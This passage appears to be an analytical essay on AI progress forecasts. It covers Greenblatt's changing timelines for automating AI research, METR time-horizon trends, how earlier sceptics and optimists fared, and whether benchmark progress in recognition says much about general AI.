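Greenblatt's estimates are useful because he published what he expected, what he saw and how he changed his mind. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. He thought progress in 2025 might be very fast because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger models, in which case METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August.

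Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) appeared shortly after GPT-5, whose time horizon METR later put at 214 minutes. In it, Greenblatt found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but without a very large jump. He suspected that much of the speed-up came from a single model, OpenAI's o3, and that the pace had since moved back towards the old average.

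He expected AI to start speeding up research substantially once models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. If the length of tasks they could complete at that rate doubled every 170 days, which he thought likely, this would take four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would need a doubling every 96 days, and he put the chance of that at about 25%.

He thought it would probably take about two years to get from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, the programming side of AI research. Automating the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to study, might take another three months to a year and a half. He allowed for the fact that faster AI research could shorten both steps. He lowered his estimate for 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his estimate for 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

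The smaller change for 2033 makes sense, because the evidence pointed both ways. Progress at or above the old trend was a reason to doubt that AI had reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4, and so to expect fast progress to last. But it mostly ruled out the scenarios in which everything happened within three or four years.

Greenblatt's odds of full automation by 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:5.7. By Bayes' rule, this is the right change if the evidence of 2025 was about half as likely in a world where full automation comes by then as in one where it doesn't. The update is moderate and defensible. Replying to a reader at Redwood Research, Greenblatt said that most of the change did not come from GPT-5, whose release was just a convenient time to write down his conclusions for the year.

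Over the following months, progress was faster than Greenblatt had expected. With a doubling every 170 days, GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes would have grown to about 7.5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, which corresponds to a doubling every 104 days, close to the 96 days that Greenblatt had thought unlikely. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR's estimates are uncertain for time horizons this long.

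By March 2026 he had raised his estimates for the end of 2028 to about 30% for parity in AI research and 26% for full automation. The second figure is almost identical to his initial estimate in January 2025.

He was most surprised by how well models did on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected their time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's collection. He now thought it was at least 20 times as long, between a month and several years of human work. In his own experiments, models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, although the code was of low quality.

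Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests for its own program and keep fixing whatever fails them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. This works much less well when the result is hard to check. On a hard AI research task, the same set-up produced between a few days and a little over a week of progress. The models were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

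Greenblatt's August 2025 estimate was wrong because he had not foreseen that one type of task would improve much faster than the others. He had judged the overall trend reasonably well from the data he had, and a longer look at GPT-5 could hardly have corrected the error.

### The record of sceptics and optimists

Constantin's 2017 review of deep learning was an early attempt to judge general progress from benchmark curves. She found large jumps in speech and image recognition but no clear gain over the earlier trend in language processing or strategy games. She suspected that deep learning suited sensory data and might struggle with concepts and symbols. She saw no evidence that the algorithms of that time were leading to general AI in the near future.

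She was right about the near future, since nothing resembling general AI appeared in the next few years. Her observation that steady gains require exponentially growing computation has also held up. But her guess about language was wrong. Language became deep learning's greatest success, and models went on to solve advanced mathematics problems. Her own data included a sign of this progress. Google's new translation system scored no better than others on the standard automatic measure, but people rated its translations 60 to 87% better. She noted that the measure might be a poor one, which was probably the better explanation.

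Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) made a more theoretical case that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". It opened with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, who was then at Google and later created ARC-AGI, that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory".

Marcus argued that deep learning needs far too much data, whereas a person can learn a new concept from one definition. This criticism still holds. Naam observes that even the strongest models need much more training data than people and have trouble learning from experience. Fixing this will probably take new methods, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

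Marcus also argued that networks learn superficial patterns that fail when conditions change. He cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Models have become much more robust since, but EVA-02, the ImageNet leader, still lost a third of its accuracy when researchers removed an object's surroundings.

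His claim about hierarchical structure has held up worst. He thought that networks had no natural way to represent phrases nested inside other phrases. Computer code has similar nesting, which a compiler has to analyse, and Greenblatt mentions a working compiler for the programming language C that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Networks may still represent nested structure in an unnatural way, but they can use it.

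Image and speech recognition both kept improving for years after 2018, so neither had hit a wall by then. Marcus's conclusion that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques is harder to judge. Today's systems give him some support, because they use separate software to search the web, run programs and check proofs. But a deep network still controls when they use these tools and what they do with the results.

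Specialists who were less sceptical made a similar mistake. The AI100 panel of 2021 expected less from scaling than the following five years delivered. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), a notice for a talk on the latest AI100 report, lists as one of its topics why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The panel had access to the relevant evidence, since GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and researchers had already published the curves that relate prediction error to computation. But those curves did not show which abilities would come with a lower error, so experts had to judge that themselves.

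Forecasting panels have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Extending the trend in time horizons can also produce forecasts that are too low. Growth from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes at the average rate since 2019 would have led to a horizon of about eight hours by March 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours.

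Optimists have more often gone wrong about what high scores lead to. *AI 2027* expected models to complete 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026. Naam compares this with several measurements:

| Measure | Length of task at 80% success |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s forecast for July 2026 | 11 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR's tasks | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated from the Capabilities Index | 4 hours |
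| GPT-6 Astra, estimated from the Capabilities Index | 11 hours |
| OpenAI's models on its own research tasks, to July 2026 | 15 minutes |

The scenario was only slightly too fast when judged by the benchmark estimates, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Its authors have said that events are following it more closely than they expected. Judged by OpenAI's own records, however, it was 44 times too fast. Even on research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time.

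The true gap between benchmarks and company work is probably smaller than the 16-fold difference implied by Naam's comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure counts only tasks completed without intervention, and a researcher may step in to save time when the model would have succeeded anyway. Greenblatt's impression in early 2026 was that time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Neither estimate comes from a controlled comparison on matched tasks, which only the companies could carry out.

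Anthropic made an even bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. Such AI would match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt doubted the forecast at the time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chart of its own research showed that Claude took part in more than 90% of tasks but still completed none entirely by itself. The forecast could come true only with extraordinary progress in the next few months.

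### From recognition to general ability

Constantin and Marcus both used results in recognition to judge the prospects for general AI. This approach has some merit, because the same methods often work in several fields. Deep networks proved effective in speech recognition around 2011 and in image recognition in 2012, and similar networks, trained with much more data and computation, later transformed language processing. Someone who took the early recognition results as a sign of a widely useful method would have been right, though confirmation might have taken a decade.

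Error on ImageNet also fell as computation increased, along the same kind of curve that language models later followed. Progress in recognition was therefore early evidence that larger networks would keep improving, though slowly and with increasing amounts of computation.

A flat stretch in recognition has been much less informative. Language models were about to improve rapidly around 2017, when people read the ImageNet and speech results as signs that deep learning was reaching a limit. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. One case proves little, but a forecaster who took that flattening as a warning would have got the next eight years badly wrong.

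Because ImageNet is at its ceiling, its scores since 2022 would have been flat whether general AI was two years away or fifty, so the flat curve should not change a forecaster's estimate of when general AI will arrive. A long flat stretch on the Capabilities Index, however, would be a reason to revise that estimate.

Fast progress in recognition can make transformative AI seem nearer than it is. Recognition tasks have known correct answers, which makes them easy to train on and score. AI research, management and most other professional work involve decisions whose quality may not be clear for months. Greenblatt finds that AI improves much more slowly at making such decisions than at completing well-defined tasks. A system could therefore reach human accuracy on every recognition benchmark and still be far from able to run a research project.

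Forecasters now commonly make the same inference from progress in mathematics instead of images. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI research to follow the same path, because it too rewards persistence and contains many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make. This argument is stronger than the one from recognition, since research and mathematics both require long chains of reasoning. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas testing a new training method may require a large and expensive experiment.

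Cunningham and colleagues model this difference by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could speed up its own development on tasks that are easy to check while its value to hospitals, courts or factories grew at the old pace. Progress might also spread to broad capabilities, for example if faster research produced a method that learned from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, so even clear proof of a narrow acceleration would not settle when transformative AI will arrive.

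Recognition still matters for the broad milestones because some of them include physical work. A robot in a mine or a factory has to see what it is doing, whereas AI research takes place mostly in text and code, and a model that can't read a clock may do it well. A real plateau in vision, on tests where scores could still rise substantially, would therefore be a good reason to push back Greenblatt's 2034 date for parity in the physical economy, but little reason to change his 2031 date for AI research.
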